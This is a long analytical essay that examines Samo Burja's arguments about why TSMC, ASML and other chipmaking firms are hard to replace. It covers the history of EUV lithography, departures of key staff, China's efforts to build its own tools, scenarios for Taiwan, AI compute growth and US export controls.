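# Samo Burja on chipmaking, Taiwan and who can build frontier AI

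## Samo Burja, Bismarck Analysis and how AI chips are made

Samo Burja writes about institutions and runs Bismarck Analysis, a political risk consultancy in San Francisco. He argues that advanced computer chips, and therefore the most capable AI models, depend on a few firms whose skills are very hard to copy. Developers train those models on many thousands of specialised chips at once. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes most of the chips and depends on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. If Burja is right, a government cannot secure its own supply just by spending money, and a war over Taiwan would destroy chipmaking capability that would take a long time to replace, even with generous funding.

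Burja founded Bismarck Analysis in 2017. The firm sells institutional analysis to clients in North America and Europe, according to the Long Now Foundation's *People of Long Now*. Burja was also a research fellow at that foundation from 2020 to 2023, studying how institutions last for centuries, according to the notes for *Samo Burja*, an episode of the Manifold podcast. In November 2021, the firm launched Bismarck Brief, a newsletter on industries, organisations and their leaders. The *Bismarck Brief* page on Reletter, a newsletter directory, showed a count of 246 issues by June 2026.

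Most of this work is for paying readers. A subscription costs $1,060 a year, and free readers get only occasional short reports, according to Sidestack's *Bismarck Brief*. The four newest issues in Reletter's listing were all paywalled, including one on Meta's attempt to build frontier models and one on "neoclouds", companies that rent out computing power for AI. Only a title and a summary of two or three sentences were public for each. The Briefs on TSMC, ASML and the optics maker Zeiss belong to the same series. Readers without a subscription can check a paywalled Brief's summary and what Burja has said in threads and podcasts, but not the full argument.

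### Live players, traditions of knowledge and functional institutions

To describe the chip industry, Burja used terms that had nothing to do with chips. A *live player* is a person or tightly coordinated group able to do things it has not done before, while a *dead player* works from a script. A dead player can be rich and dominate a market for years, as long as nothing happens that the script doesn't cover.

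A *tradition of knowledge* is a body of knowledge that several successive generations of scholars or practitioners have worked on successfully. Burja classifies traditions by what later generations received. A tradition is living if they received the knowledge and understand it, dead if they received the texts and outward forms without the understanding, and lost if they received nothing. Monks who chant the instructions for meditation but never meditate are an example of a dead tradition.

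Burja argues that traditions die easily because much skill is never put into words. His example is a craftsman who writes down how to carve a toy horse. The instructions describe every motion of the tools but leave out how hard to press, which the craftsman never thought to mention. Pupils can then end up with what Burja calls counterfeit understanding, where they repeat the teacher's statements and pass the tests but cannot do the work. Traditions of making physical goods are vulnerable too, and Burja thinks it is probably harder to teach someone to make a precision machine tool than to coach children's baseball. The best evidence that a tradition is alive is a chain of masters and apprentices whose work shares methods and ideas. The survival of a building or a company name is poor evidence.

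The third term, *functional institution*, means roughly an organisation that does what it exists to do. In *Functional Institutions are the exception*, Burja argues that such organisations are rare, that in any field a few outperform the rest by orders of magnitude, and that founding a new one is much easier than repairing a broken one. One reader liked the essay but complained that it made many bold claims one after another and supported them mostly with anecdotes and simple models. Burja partly agreed, saying that the essay was compressed and that the evidence was in the longer works it linked to. The complaint applies to much of Burja's writing. The concepts are clear enough to use, but nobody has measured how often functional institutions occur or how fast traditions decay.

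Together, the terms change what an analyst asks about a company like TSMC. Burja would want to know who in the company can solve a new manufacturing problem and who trained them, whereas an analyst looking at a market share of 70 per cent would ask about prices, capacity and competitors' spending. Burja would also ask about succession, because a founder has to hand over both the authority to run the institution and the skill to run it well, and an heir can easily receive the first without the second. Nvidia, which designs most AI chips, has had the same chief executive, Jensen Huang, since 1993, so it has never faced that handover, and its sales figures can't be used to predict how it would go.

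Readers of Burja's essay on traditions raised two objections that matter for chips. One is that practical results correct mistaken knowledge without any special institution, as when a farmer who has misunderstood farming gets a bad harvest. This check is unusually strict in chipmaking. A factory constantly measures its yield, the share of working chips on each wafer, and counterfeit understanding would show up there within weeks. That supports the view that TSMC's tradition is alive, but it also means that a competitor learning the trade gets the same fast correction.

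The other objection is that people do revive lost skills. Enthusiasts have rebuilt fifteenth-century European swordsmanship from surviving manuals, with no living teacher. Whether something similar could work for a chip factory depends on how much of the skill is written down and how long the factory's funders are willing to wait.

### One AI chip, stage by stage

Demand for these chips is now large enough to affect other industries. In the notes to a June 2026 interview, *Samo Burja on Growth, Energy, and AI*, Jaffee and Burja (2026) describe AI as a demand shock that will spread through energy, manufacturing, construction and supply chains. Only a few companies are involved in making each chip. Nvidia's B200, from the Blackwell generation it announced in 2024, is a convenient example.

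**Design.** Nvidia's engineers lay out the circuits, 208 billion transistors on two pieces of silicon, but the company owns no factory that could make them. In the quarter that ended in October 2025, Nvidia took in $51.2 billion from data centres. AMD, its closest direct competitor, reported $4.3 billion for its data-centre business in roughly the same months, including sales of ordinary server processors. Nvidia's share of the two firms' total was about 92 per cent. That figure leaves out the chips Google and Amazon design for their own data centres, which are probably the more serious alternative. Nvidia's customers are also tied to CUDA, the software layer that programmers have written for since 2007.

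**Manufacture.** TSMC is a foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs. Its fabs (chip factories) build circuits on silicon wafers in hundreds of steps of coating, printing, etching and cleaning. The research firm TrendForce put TSMC's share of world foundry revenue at 70.2 per cent in the second quarter of 2025, with Samsung at 7.3 per cent and China's SMIC at 5.1 per cent. Those figures cover both old and new processes, and TSMC's share is larger at the leading edge, the most advanced processes in volume production. Samsung and Intel are the only other companies with comparable processes.

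**Lithography machines.** The printing step sets the size of the features. A lithography machine projects a pattern onto the wafer with light, and the smallest feature it can print follows a simple rule:

smallest feature = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather. The factor k stands for everything else in the process, and engineers have pushed it down to about 0.3. ASML says that in 2007 it shipped a machine with an aperture of 1.35, then the highest in the industry, which sent the light through a layer of water between the lens and the wafer to reach that figure. Such machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres, so the rule gives features of about 43 nanometres. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, which gives features of about 12 nanometres even with a smaller aperture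 of 0.33.

A fab can make finer features than that with the older machines by printing one layer in several passes. On a seven-nanometre process, one EUV pass can replace three or four of these, according to Works in Progress' *How ASML took over the world*, and a five-nanometre process without EUV might need as many as a hundred steps. ASML makes all commercial EUV machines, which sell for more than $120 million each. Nikon and Canon of Japan still sell the older kinds. Canon also offers a machine that stamps patterns onto the wafer, but no leading chipmaker uses it for processors like Nvidia's.

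**Optics.** Glass and air both absorb EUV light, so the machine works in a vacuum and steers the light with mirrors. Each mirror loses about 30 per cent of the light, leaving less than 3 per cent after ten mirrors, which is why small flaws in the coatings matter so much. Zeiss, the German optics company, is the only supplier of these mirrors, and ASML owns 24.9 per cent of the Zeiss subsidiary that makes them.

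An AI processor spends much of its time waiting for data, so Nvidia surrounds it with high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips wired together vertically through the silicon. The B200 has eight stacks. Three companies make this memory. Counterpoint, another research firm, put SK Hynix's share of shipments in the second quarter of 2025 at 62 per cent, Micron's at 21 and Samsung's at 17. Samsung had led the wider market for working memory for about three decades until SK Hynix passed it in early 2025.

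**Packaging.** The final step is to join the processor and memory so closely that they behave almost like one chip. TSMC does this for Nvidia with a method called CoWoS, which places them side by side on a shared base with very fine wiring. Intel has a competing method, and the packaging companies ASE and Amkor do some of the work. Packaging capacity has been in short supply. In mid-2025 Morgan Stanley expected Nvidia alone to take about 60 per cent of the world's CoWoS output in 2026.

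### Why a stage can have only one supplier

Several of these stages are chokepoints, meaning they have one or very few suppliers and no quick substitute. Chokepoints can arise for different reasons, and the fix depends on the reason.

Cost is the obvious reason there are so few suppliers. A leading-edge fab costs more than $20 billion, and the market may only be big enough for two or three companies that can keep building them. Where cost is the only reason, a government with enough money can create another supplier, though that supplier may never be profitable.

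Patents and other laws can also keep competitors out. But a patent lasts about twenty years, and its owner has to publish the invention to get it. A monopoly that rested on patents alone would therefore end when they expired, and competitors could learn part of how to make the invention by reading them. Export laws can stop a would-be competitor from buying the machines it would need to practise on.

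Burja's case rests mainly on skill that nobody can write down, and Samsung is the best evidence for it. Samsung has plenty of money, buys EUV machines from ASML just as TSMC does, and started using them in production at about the same time. Its foundry revenue in 2025 was still only about a tenth of TSMC's, so neither money nor access to the tools explains the gap.

TSMC's lead need not come from a tradition of knowledge in Burja's sense, though. TSMC makes more wafers than anyone else, so it sees more defects and learns from them sooner, and the better yields bring in more orders. It also sells no products of its own, while Samsung makes phones and chips that compete with those of its potential customers. Those two facts could explain much of the gap without any appeal to knowledge passed from masters to apprentices. The two explanations lead to different policies. If the advantage comes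 from volume, guaranteed orders would let a second manufacturer catch up. If it comes from a tradition, that manufacturer would first need to find people who can fill the orders.

There is some evidence that people matter a great deal in chipmaking. Liang Mong-song, a senior TSMC researcher, left in 2009 and later joined Samsung, which then closed much of its gap with TSMC. TSMC evidently thought his knowledge was important enough to sue over, and in 2015 Taiwan's Supreme Court barred him from working for Samsung until the end of that year. Liang later helped run SMIC, which then advanced several process generations. The case fits Burja's view that skill is held by people, but it weakens the stronger claim that outsiders cannot copy that skill, since they can copy some of it by hiring.

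### The stock-market test

In September 2024 Bismarck published a check on its method. The companies it had profiled and judged to be led by live players had risen 105 per cent, against 25 per cent for the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Few consultancies test their judgements against any numerical measure.

It may not prove much, because the Brief was less than three years old, and over so short a period even the benchmark's return depends on the starting date. The S&P 500 rose 33.78 per cent, before dividends, in the three years to 30 September 2024, according to S&P Dow Jones Indices' *U.S. Equities September 2024* (2024).

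A few companies can also easily distort an average of share prices. Hendrik Bessembinder, a finance professor at Arizona State University, found that the best 4 per cent of listed companies account for the entire net gain of the American stock market since 1926, according to the W. P. Carey School of Business's *Depressed enough yet?* (2019). If Bismarck had picked twenty companies, and eighteen matched the index at 25 per cent while the other two rose 825 per cent, the average gain would be exactly 105 per cent. That result would come from two excellent picks and provide little evidence about live players in general.

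However, a randomly chosen stock has less than a one in three chance of beating the market over ten years, Bessembinder says in W. P. Carey School of Business' *Stock-picking is fun. But the odds of winning are dismal* (2025), and the burden of proof is on anyone who claims to choose better than at random. Bismarck could partly meet it by reporting how many of its live players beat the index, and by how much the typical one did.

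The result has no control group. Bismarck chose which companies to profile, decided which of them had live players in charge, and chose when to publish the result. The natural comparison is with the profiled companies that it judged to be dead players. If those also rose by 100 per cent, the label added nothing, and Bismarck was just writing about the right industries during a boom in technology shares. A comparison with similar companies in the same industries would also help. The timing of each label matters too, because leaders are called live players largely for doing something new and succeeding at it, so a label applied after the price moved would be close to circular.

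Even a perfect version of this test would provide little evidence for or against the argument about chips, because share prices rise most when companies do better than investors expected. If investors already knew that a firm had a skill nobody could copy, its shares would do no better than the index. The shares of a firm with no such skill could double because of one good product.

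## 2022 to 2023: why TSMC and ASML are hard to replace

Bismarck's Brief on TSMC's central role in the global chip industry is for subscribers, but the firm set out the main argument in a short public thread. The thread lists TSMC founder Morris Chang's age as 91, which dates it to between July 2022 and July 2023. TSMC was then worth $420 billion.

Bismarck attributed TSMC's advantage entirely to its ability to manufacture the most advanced chips quickly, in large numbers and with few defects. It traced this skill to Chang, who brought "a key tradition of knowledge" from the American company Texas Instruments to Taiwan in the 1980s. Bismarck thought the biggest threat to TSMC was most likely its own executives and employees, who might take their knowledge elsewhere, perhaps to China.

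TSMC's dominance is undisputed. Chiang (2022), in *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company*, put its share of advanced chips at over 90 per cent. The claims about where its skill came from and how that skill might leave are more open to question.

### What Chang brought to Taiwan

Chang spent 25 years at Texas Instruments, where he became known as a young engineer for raising the yield on a transistor line from almost nothing to more than 20 per cent. TSMC's low defect rates plausibly owe something to that training.

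But Taiwan had started learning to make chips well before Chang arrived in 1985. The government founded the Industrial Technology Research Institute in 1973. The institute licensed a manufacturing process from RCA, an American electronics company, and trained a generation of engineers on it, according to King's College London's *How Taiwan came to dominate the global chip industry*. An interviewee in ChinaTalk's *How Taiwan Sees the Chip War* recalls that 40 to 50 people went to RCA to learn the technology and bring it back. The institute's pilot plant soon had better yields than RCA. When Chang founded TSMC in 1987, the Dutch electronics company Philips took a 27.5 per cent stake.

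Chang therefore took charge of people who already had a tradition, which came from a different American company, RCA. RCA was preparing to leave the chip business and was willing to teach. This matters for the argument about copying because a few dozen students were enough to get Taiwan started but not to reach the leading edge. RCA's process was already dated, and Taiwan needed decades more practice to catch up with the best American and Japanese firms.

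Bismarck also called Chang the key live player behind TSMC, although he had retired in 2018. The company's history gives mixed evidence on whether it needs him. Gilbert and Rosenthal recount in *TSMC Remastered* that Chang first retired at 74 and came back at 78. Since he retired again in 2018, TSMC has kept its lead under managers who rose through the company. By Burja's own standard, that is better evidence of a living tradition than anything in Chang's biography.

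### ASML and the Dutch tradition

In its public Brief on ASML, Bismarck traced the company's monopoly to an old Dutch tradition of knowledge. In November 2023 it wrote more broadly that every technological feat, including AI, has a tradition of knowledge behind it.

The claim is almost impossible to refute when stated that broadly. Anyone who does something difficult has learned part of it from someone else, so a historian can always find a lineage afterwards. The claim about ASML is more useful because it names a country, and the history of EUV could count against it.

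Part of ASML's history fits this account. The company began inside Philips, whose engineers used the firm's experience in optics and precision mechanics to build a prototype lithography machine. Philips spun the project off in 1984. Martin van den Brink joined that year, was co-leading a flagship project within 18 months, and stayed until he retired as president and chief technical officer in 2024, according to Works in Progress' *The world's most complex machine* (2026). His career covered nearly all of ASML's history, so the company's technical leadership has only recently changed hands.

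ASML was not successful at first, despite its inheritance from Philips. Its first product, which moved the wafer table with oil pressure, leaked and failed commercially. Its breakthrough came in 1991 with a machine that was less precise than Nikon's. Customers liked it because ASML had built it from separate modules, which engineers could repair quickly on site. ASML had chosen that design because it lacked the money and expertise to make the components itself.

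EUV lithography came largely from outside the Netherlands. According to ASML's own history, Hofman's *Making EUV* (2022), Hiroo Kinoshita of the Japanese telephone company NTT projected the first EUV images in the mid-1980s, building on Russian research into mirrors. His colleagues were sceptical. The reviewers of a 1986 proposal from AT&T's Bell Labs to the American government were sceptical too, and thought that silicon chips would never need features as small as 100 nanometres.

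American government laboratories did much of the early development of EUV lithography, as VerWey shows in *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (2024). When the Department of Energy ended its funding, a group of companies led by Intel took over in 1997. The group, EUV LLC, committed $250 million to the laboratories and got access to more than 100 researchers there and the rights to their inventions.

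ASML also started its own EUV programme in 1997, and soon formed a European consortium with Zeiss and others. The Dutch research institute TNO, one of its early partners, recalls in *A partnership built on the dream of EUV success* (2023) that ASML needed specialists from outside its field. In 1999 ASML also joined the American group, after promising to build a factory in the United States and to buy 55 per cent of the components for its EUV machines from American suppliers. Works in Progress reports that nobody enforced the promise about components.

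Nikon and Canon, the Japanese companies then leading the lithography market, could not join the EUV LLC consortium because the American government feared Japanese competition. The consortium's former head later wrote that their exclusion had prevented a robust competitive market for EUV machines from developing. In 2001 ASML bought Silicon Valley Group, the only American lithography company in the consortium, and became the only toolmaker left in it. ASML's monopoly is therefore due in good part to the American government's decision to exclude the Japanese companies.

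The exclusion is only part of the explanation, since Japan had Kinoshita, government funding and a research programme with ten chipmakers, which reported an early prototype in 2002. But Nikon was also spending heavily on other methods, including machines that used 157-nanometre light and needed lenses made from a brittle crystal. ASML instead took the advice of Burn Lin, a TSMC researcher, and put water under the lens of its existing machines, a method called immersion lithography. By 2005 ASML had 53 per cent of the market, and the profits helped pay for EUV. Canon stopped developing EUV in 2009 and Nikon in 2011, when costs had become too high.

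ASML nearly ran out of money as well. In 2012 it sold 23 per cent of itself to Intel, Samsung and TSMC, which also agreed to help pay for the research. By VerWey's figures, Intel committed $4 billion and the other two $1 billion each. ASML then bought Cymer, a San Diego company that was developing the light source.

The light source was the last big obstacle. Every second, 50,000 droplets of tin fall through it, and a laser has to hit each one twice. The first pulse flattens the droplet and the second turns it into a plasma that gives off EUV light. Engineers from TSMC and ASML worked on it together until a machine could process 500 wafers a day for a month. They halved the size of the droplets, which reduced the debris landing on the mirror that collects the light. Phones with chips made this way went on sale in 2019, thirteen years after ASML shipped its first prototypes.

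### A few experts, a firm or a network

Burja's terms suggest a shortage of people who have the skill and can teach it. In its thread on TSMC, Bismarck did not estimate how many such people there are, which makes the claim hard to test. The number also matters for policy, because a government could hire fifty people, but fifty thousand would call for a very different approach.

Taiwan sent 40 to 50 people to RCA. Intel's consortium funded a little over 100 researchers. ASML assigned only a small team to its prototype in 2001. So a small group can start a technology like this or carry it to another country. Getting it into volume production took far more people, most of whom worked for other organizations.

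About 5,000 suppliers contribute to an EUV machine, and ASML reportedly makes only 15 per cent of it in-house. VerWey calls the machine "Dutch in name only". The lasers come from Trumpf in Germany. Japan lost the race to build the machine, but the Japanese companies AGC and Hoya make the blanks for the masks that carry the chip patterns, and other Japanese firms make much of the light-sensitive coating for the wafers. In 2022, when ASML was trying to raise its output from 40 EUV machines a year to about 60, the head of its EUV factory told Hofman that the main difficulty was getting suppliers to expand.

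But a network is not enough by itself. Intel and its partners owned the inventions from the American laboratories, yet no American company makes EUV machines. The defence company Northrop Grumman acquired a developer of EUV light sources, shut that work down and gave the patents and other intellectual property to the University of Central Florida in 2004. Owning the inventions did not keep the skill in use, much as Burja would predict. A company also had to make 100,000 parts from different suppliers work together, and only ASML has managed that.

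The evidence fits an amended version of Bismarck's account. ASML has a tradition of designing and integrating the whole machine, and several of its suppliers, most of them not Dutch, have traditions that are just as hard to copy. Dutch science has become more closely tied to ASML over time, but some of those ties came after the breakthrough. ASML helped found the Advanced Research Center for Nanolithography, the subject of Brookhuis's *ASML and Dutch Physics* (2025), in 2014, a year after shipping its first production EUV machine. A second ASML would be harder to build than Bismarck's original account suggests, because a competitor would have to reproduce several traditions at once.

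### Staff who took their knowledge elsewhere

Bismarck warned about departing staff, a problem TSMC had already faced for twenty years. In 2003 TSMC sued SMIC, a new Chinese foundry, accusing it of hiring more than 100 TSMC employees and asking some of them for trade secrets. SMIC agreed to pay $175 million in 2005. In 2009, after losing a second case before a California jury, it agreed to pay another $200 million and give TSMC some of its shares. Even with the help of former TSMC staff, SMIC stayed several years behind TSMC.

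Liang Mong-song, the TSMC researcher who moved to Samsung and later to SMIC, had a larger effect. Samsung began volume production of 14-nanometre chips in early 2015, a few months before TSMC's equivalent process was ready. Liang became joint chief executive of SMIC in 2017. In a resignation letter in December 2020, Liang claimed to have taken the company from 28 nanometres to seven, five generations of technology, in about three years, but ultimately stayed. By 2023 a Huawei phone contained a seven-nanometre processor that SMIC had made with older lithography machines, because the Dutch government does not let ASML sell EUV machines to China.

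This is the best case for the view that one person can carry a tradition, but the letter also credits more than 2,000 engineers who worked under Liang. Samsung and SMIC already had factories, money and trained staff, but they seem to have lacked somebody who knew which approaches would work. That knowledge is very valuable to an organisation that can act on it, but having it did not remove the other limits. In December 2025 the research firm TechInsights took apart a newer Huawei processor and found that SMIC's latest process was still less dense than Samsung's five-nanometre process and TSMC's, which had been in use since 2020.

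In the best-known recent prosecution, Taiwanese prosecutors charged three former TSMC employees in August 2025 with stealing secrets of its two-nanometre process, and asked for prison sentences of up to 14 years. One had moved to Tokyo Electron, a Japanese maker of chipmaking equipment. Prosecutors allege that this engineer got former colleagues to supply confidential data so that Tokyo Electron could improve its etching machines and sell more of them to TSMC. In December 2025 prosecutors also charged Tokyo Electron's Taiwanese subsidiary. The alleged theft would have helped a supplier win orders, which is far less than enabling a competitor to make two-nanometre chips.

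TSMC's dispute with Lo Wei-jen is closer to what Bismarck had in mind. Lo, a senior vice-president at TSMC who had worked on several generations of its technology, retired in 2025 and joined Intel. TSMC sued that November, saying Lo was highly likely to pass on trade secrets. Intel rejected the allegation. Because Lo took his knowledge to an American company, the American government, which wants Intel to catch up, had less reason to object than if he had moved to China.

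### China's attempt to build EUV machines

ASML has also lost staff to Chinese competitors, which have systematically tried to hire its former engineers. At least one former employee illegally handed over proprietary information, but as of April 2026 Works in Progress saw no sign that the hiring or the leak had narrowed the gap. It also tells a story in which an ASML engineer told He Rongming, the founder of Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, China's best-known lithography company, that his company could not copy ASML's machines even if it had the blueprints. Burja makes the same argument, though the engineer had an obvious interest in saying this to a competitor.

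In December 2025 Reuters reported a more serious challenge. People with knowledge of the project told it that a team including former ASML engineers had completed a prototype EUV machine in a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen early that year. The prototype produced EUV light but had not made a working chip. The Chinese government was aiming for working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. ASML said its technology would be hard to copy.

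The prototype had still made no chips by August 2026, according to *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026). Chinese companies have done well in etching and in depositing thin layers of material, but James puts their output of lithography machines of the older kind at five a year, against 130 for ASML. In July 2026 The Straits Times, in *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools*, cited one unnamed person as saying that China had begun mass-producing its own immersion machines for delivery to major chipmakers that year. ASML was already shipping such machines in 2007.

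In October 2026 a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, showed a 15-watt prototype EUV light source and claimed that 90 per cent of it was Chinese. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, reported that it was three to five years from mass production. ASML needed 250 watts to process 125 wafers an hour. If output rises in proportion to power, 15 watts would be enough for seven or eight. The source would also have to run reliably for long periods, and poor reliability helped keep ASML's early machines out of commercial use.

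If China took as long as ASML did to get from a first prototype to chips in phones, it would finish in 2038. It will probably be quicker, because its engineers know that the method works, which ASML's did not, and some of them have done the job before. But hiring ASML's staff can supply only part of the knowledge, because other companies make most of the machine. An engineer who spent a career on ASML's light source, for example, is unlikely to know how Zeiss polishes a mirror.

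## 2025: Taiwan, export controls and plans for American chipmaking

In July 2025 Burja argued for American chipmaking in "Why Hardware Is the Way to Win the AI Race", an episode of Live Players, Burja's podcast with Erik Torenberg. According to the episode notes in Play Podcasts' *"Live Players" with Samo Burja and Erik Torenberg*, phones, cameras and self-driving cars gather the data that AI learns from, and data centres full of chips process it. A country close to the factories has an advantage in both gathering and processing data.

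The notes list short claims with little supporting argument. Two interviews with full transcripts, from 2024 and 2026, give more of Burja's reasoning but seem to contradict each other on export controls.

### Taiwan's divided interests

According to the notes, half of Taiwan's manufacturing is on the Chinese mainland, which ties its economic interests to China, while its political interests lie with the United States.

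Taiwan's economic and political interests conflicted more in 2010, when the mainland took 84 per cent of the island's approved outward investment. By 2024 it took less than 8 per cent. In 2025 the United States overtook mainland China and Hong Kong combined as Taiwan's largest export market, mainly because of AI servers. The conflict remains for assemblers such as Foxconn, which still run enormous mainland factories, but it is weaker for TSMC, whose fabs in Nanjing and Shanghai make older kinds of chip. In The Singularity's *The AI Boom Is Actually an Industrial Revolution* (2026), Burja put Taiwan's economic growth at 10 per cent and attributed it to demand from data centres. Much of that demand is American, so the boom is moving Taiwan's economic interests closer to its political ones.

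In *AI Live Players*, a Cognitive Revolution interview recorded before the American election of November 2024, Burja said, "China can destroy Taiwan. It doesn't need to take Taiwan." He added that China could also make it very hard to ship chips out. Destroying Taiwan and obstructing its chip exports are different events, and at least two others would affect chip supply in other ways.

A blockade would cut off the fuel and chemicals that Taiwan's fabs need, though it would leave the fabs intact. Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel, gets more than 40 per cent of its electricity from gas, and stores enough gas for about 11 days. Finished chips are light and could leave by air for as long as China allowed flights, so power and chemicals would probably run out first. Fortune (2023) cites an estimate by the research firm Rhodium Group that a blockade would cost the world economy $2 trillion. Production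 could restart once the blockade ended, but new advanced chips would take about three months to make.

Destroyed fabs would take years to replace. In November 2022 ASML said it planned to be able to make 90 EUV machines a year by 2025 or 2026. If TSMC lost 150, replacing the machines alone would take ASML's entire output for 20 months, even at that rate. Robert O'Brien, a former American national security adviser, said that the United States and its allies would destroy TSMC's plants themselves rather than let China have them, according to TechSpot's *Former Trump official claims the US would destroy TSMC plants*. TSMC thought that its factories could be disabled with much less violence.

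Aasholm, who writes about the chip business, asks whether China might benefit from destroying Taiwan's chip industry, but says there is no sign of such a plan. China would also lose a great deal, though less than it once would have, because American export controls already keep TSMC's best AI processors from Chinese buyers.

If China captured the fabs intact, it would still struggle to run them. They depend on hundreds of suppliers around the world, and Taiwan News argues that sanctions would cut off the chemicals, gases and machines, as well as the chip designs, which come mostly from American companies. The Council on Foreign Relations concludes that the United States can stop China from inheriting TSMC without bombing the fabs. For the first few years, Western buyers would be about as badly off as if the fabs had been destroyed. China might be able to restart them with whatever staff stayed,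 but its chances would probably be poor.

Political absorption of Taiwan would disrupt chip production least. In a scenario from the Baker Institute's *Silicon Hegemon*, China harasses traffic around the island until TSMC's market value falls from $700 billion to $300 billion, then offers to buy 51 per cent of the company, which would cost $153 billion at that valuation. The engineers would still be at work and suppliers would have no battle damage to react to, so TSMC could keep supplying chips to everyone, on terms set by Beijing. The United States would find it hard to respond because it would have to fire the first shot.

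An invasion seems less likely than much of the commentary on chips implies. The Stimson Center (2025) argues that it would be politically and militarily dangerous for China's leaders, with escalation among the main risks. In March 2026 the Estonian think tank ICDS (2026) judged that the threat had eased after changes in the Chinese army's leadership and in Taiwan's domestic politics. It doubted that war would come in 2027, the year by which Xi Jinping reportedly told the army to be ready. Neither argument deals much with a blockade or a forced sale.

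### How much computing power a halt would stop

If TSMC stopped shipping tomorrow, the chips already in data centres would keep working. How much that matters depends on how fast the stock has been growing. If total compute grows by a factor g each year and the stock today is S, then a year ago it was S/g. The share added in the last year is therefore

(S − S/g) ÷ S = 1 − 1/g

In early 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the total computing power of installed Nvidia chips was growing by a factor of about 2.3 a year. At that rate, about 57 per cent of it (1 − 1/2.3) was less than a year old.

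After a complete halt, the world would keep all of S but miss the growth. With trend growth of 2.3 times a year, it would have 43 per cent of the trend level after one year and 19 per cent after two. Epoch's later estimate, which also covers other designers' chips, was about 3.3 times a year, which would lower those figures to 30 and 9 per cent. Some chips would also fail each year without replacement.

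Existing models would therefore keep running after a halt, and developers could still train new ones and improve their methods. Plans that depend on having several times more chips next year would stop. The real loss would be somewhat smaller than these figures, because Samsung, Intel and TSMC's plants abroad would still be producing. China's fabs would keep running too. American companies own most of the existing stock, so the halt would mostly preserve their lead for the first year or two. China could then slowly reduce it.

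### Jensen Huang's ties to TSMC

According to the notes, Nvidia's dominance is partly due to Jensen Huang's Taiwanese-American background and his friendships with TSMC's leaders. Burja thinks these ties amount to a "Taiwan lobby" in Silicon Valley. Nvidia has been a TSMC customer since the 1990s, and Huang and Morris Chang have often told the story of how they met.

But TSMC makes its best processes available to Nvidia's competitors too. CSIS's *Taiwan's Semiconductor Dominance*, written several years ago, lists Apple, Amazon, Google and Qualcomm beside Nvidia as companies that got nearly 90 per cent of their chips from Taiwanese manufacturers. TSMC also makes AMD's and Broadcom's best processors. Apple usually gets each new process first. Its phones had three-nanometre chips in 2023, while Nvidia's Blackwell processors, announced the following year, still used an improved version of an older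 process. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, was born in Taiwan, as Nvidia's was, but AMD is not the market leader. Nvidia has not used TSMC exclusively either. In 2020 it had Samsung make the chips for its main line of gaming cards.

Personal trust could matter more in packaging, where TSMC has had to ration capacity and Nvidia has taken the largest share. But the size of Nvidia's orders could also explain that share. In late 2025 Nvidia had about $50 billion in commitments to its suppliers, and any manufacturer would favour a customer who orders that much that far ahead. To show that friendship played a part, Burja would need a case where TSMC turned down a better offer in favour of Nvidia. CUDA, the software that keeps Nvidia's customers from leaving, is a more convincing reason for its lead, and TSMC had nothing to do with it. Burja's 2026 remark that TSMC has "quite a bit of power over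 Nvidia" also fits an ordinary supplier relationship.

### Did export controls come too late?

In October 2022 the American government restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. In the 2024 interview, Burja called the chip ban "too little, too late". Burja thought a ban in about 2010 could have kept China from developing advanced chips, but that by 2022 a ban worked as a subsidy for Chinese chip designers. Nvidia could sell China only a weakened chip, so a Chinese designer could win a huge home market just by beating that chip. The July 2025 notes repeat the claim.

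The part about the weakened chip has held up well. On paper, Huawei's Ascend 910C does about five times as many calculations per second as the H20, which Nvidia designed to comply with the export controls, although the H20 moves data to and from memory faster.

The claim that controls made China start building its own chip industry is weaker. China set up its first national chip investment fund in 2014, eight years before the controls, and a second one in 2019. The controls added customers by giving Chinese AI companies that had preferred Nvidia a reason to buy from Huawei.

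Huawei still cannot make enough AI chips. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that it planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026, and up to 1.6 million processor dies across the Ascend range. In *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025), Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations estimated that even with generous assumptions, Huawei's 2026 output would have about 4 per cent of the computing power of Nvidia's, down from 5 per cent in 2025. Huawei's earlier output may also overstate what China can make alone, because many of the dies in its processors came from TSMC, which had made them for an intermediary.

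Chinese developers' continued demand for American chips is the best recent evidence that four years of export controls have not made China independent of them. These developers had been renting Nvidia processors in data centres outside China, which the older rules allowed. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026). Moonshot, a leading Chinese AI developer, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses that access entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Such a delay would not put Moonshot out of business, and a company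 hoping for softer rules has reason to sound worried. Still, losing the rented chips would matter much less if Huawei's were a good and plentiful substitute.

In 2026 Burja praised an earlier control, saying that the American government had blocked ASML from selling its machines to China in 2018 and that without this "there would be no US advantage in AI". More precisely, the Dutch government let ASML's export licence lapse in 2019, after American pressure that began in 2018. The two positions can be reconciled, because keeping out machines makes it harder for China to produce chips, while keeping out chips gives Chinese producers a protected market. Burja could consistently support strict controls on machines and relaxed ones on chips.

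But Burja's 2026 claim goes too far. He says SMIC would have caught up with TSMC if it had EUV machines, because retired TSMC engineers work there. Samsung has had EUV machines for years and also hired a former senior TSMC researcher, but it has not caught up. If machines and a few hires were enough, TSMC's skill would be much easier to copy than Burja usually says.

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, has argued for roughly that consistent version. *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness* (2025) proposes letting Chinese companies have chips made at TSMC while tightening the limits on chipmaking equipment. Thompson reasons that China has a strong incentive to leave Taiwan alone if it depends on TSMC as much as America does, whereas if America cuts China off, the destruction of TSMC would hurt mainly America.

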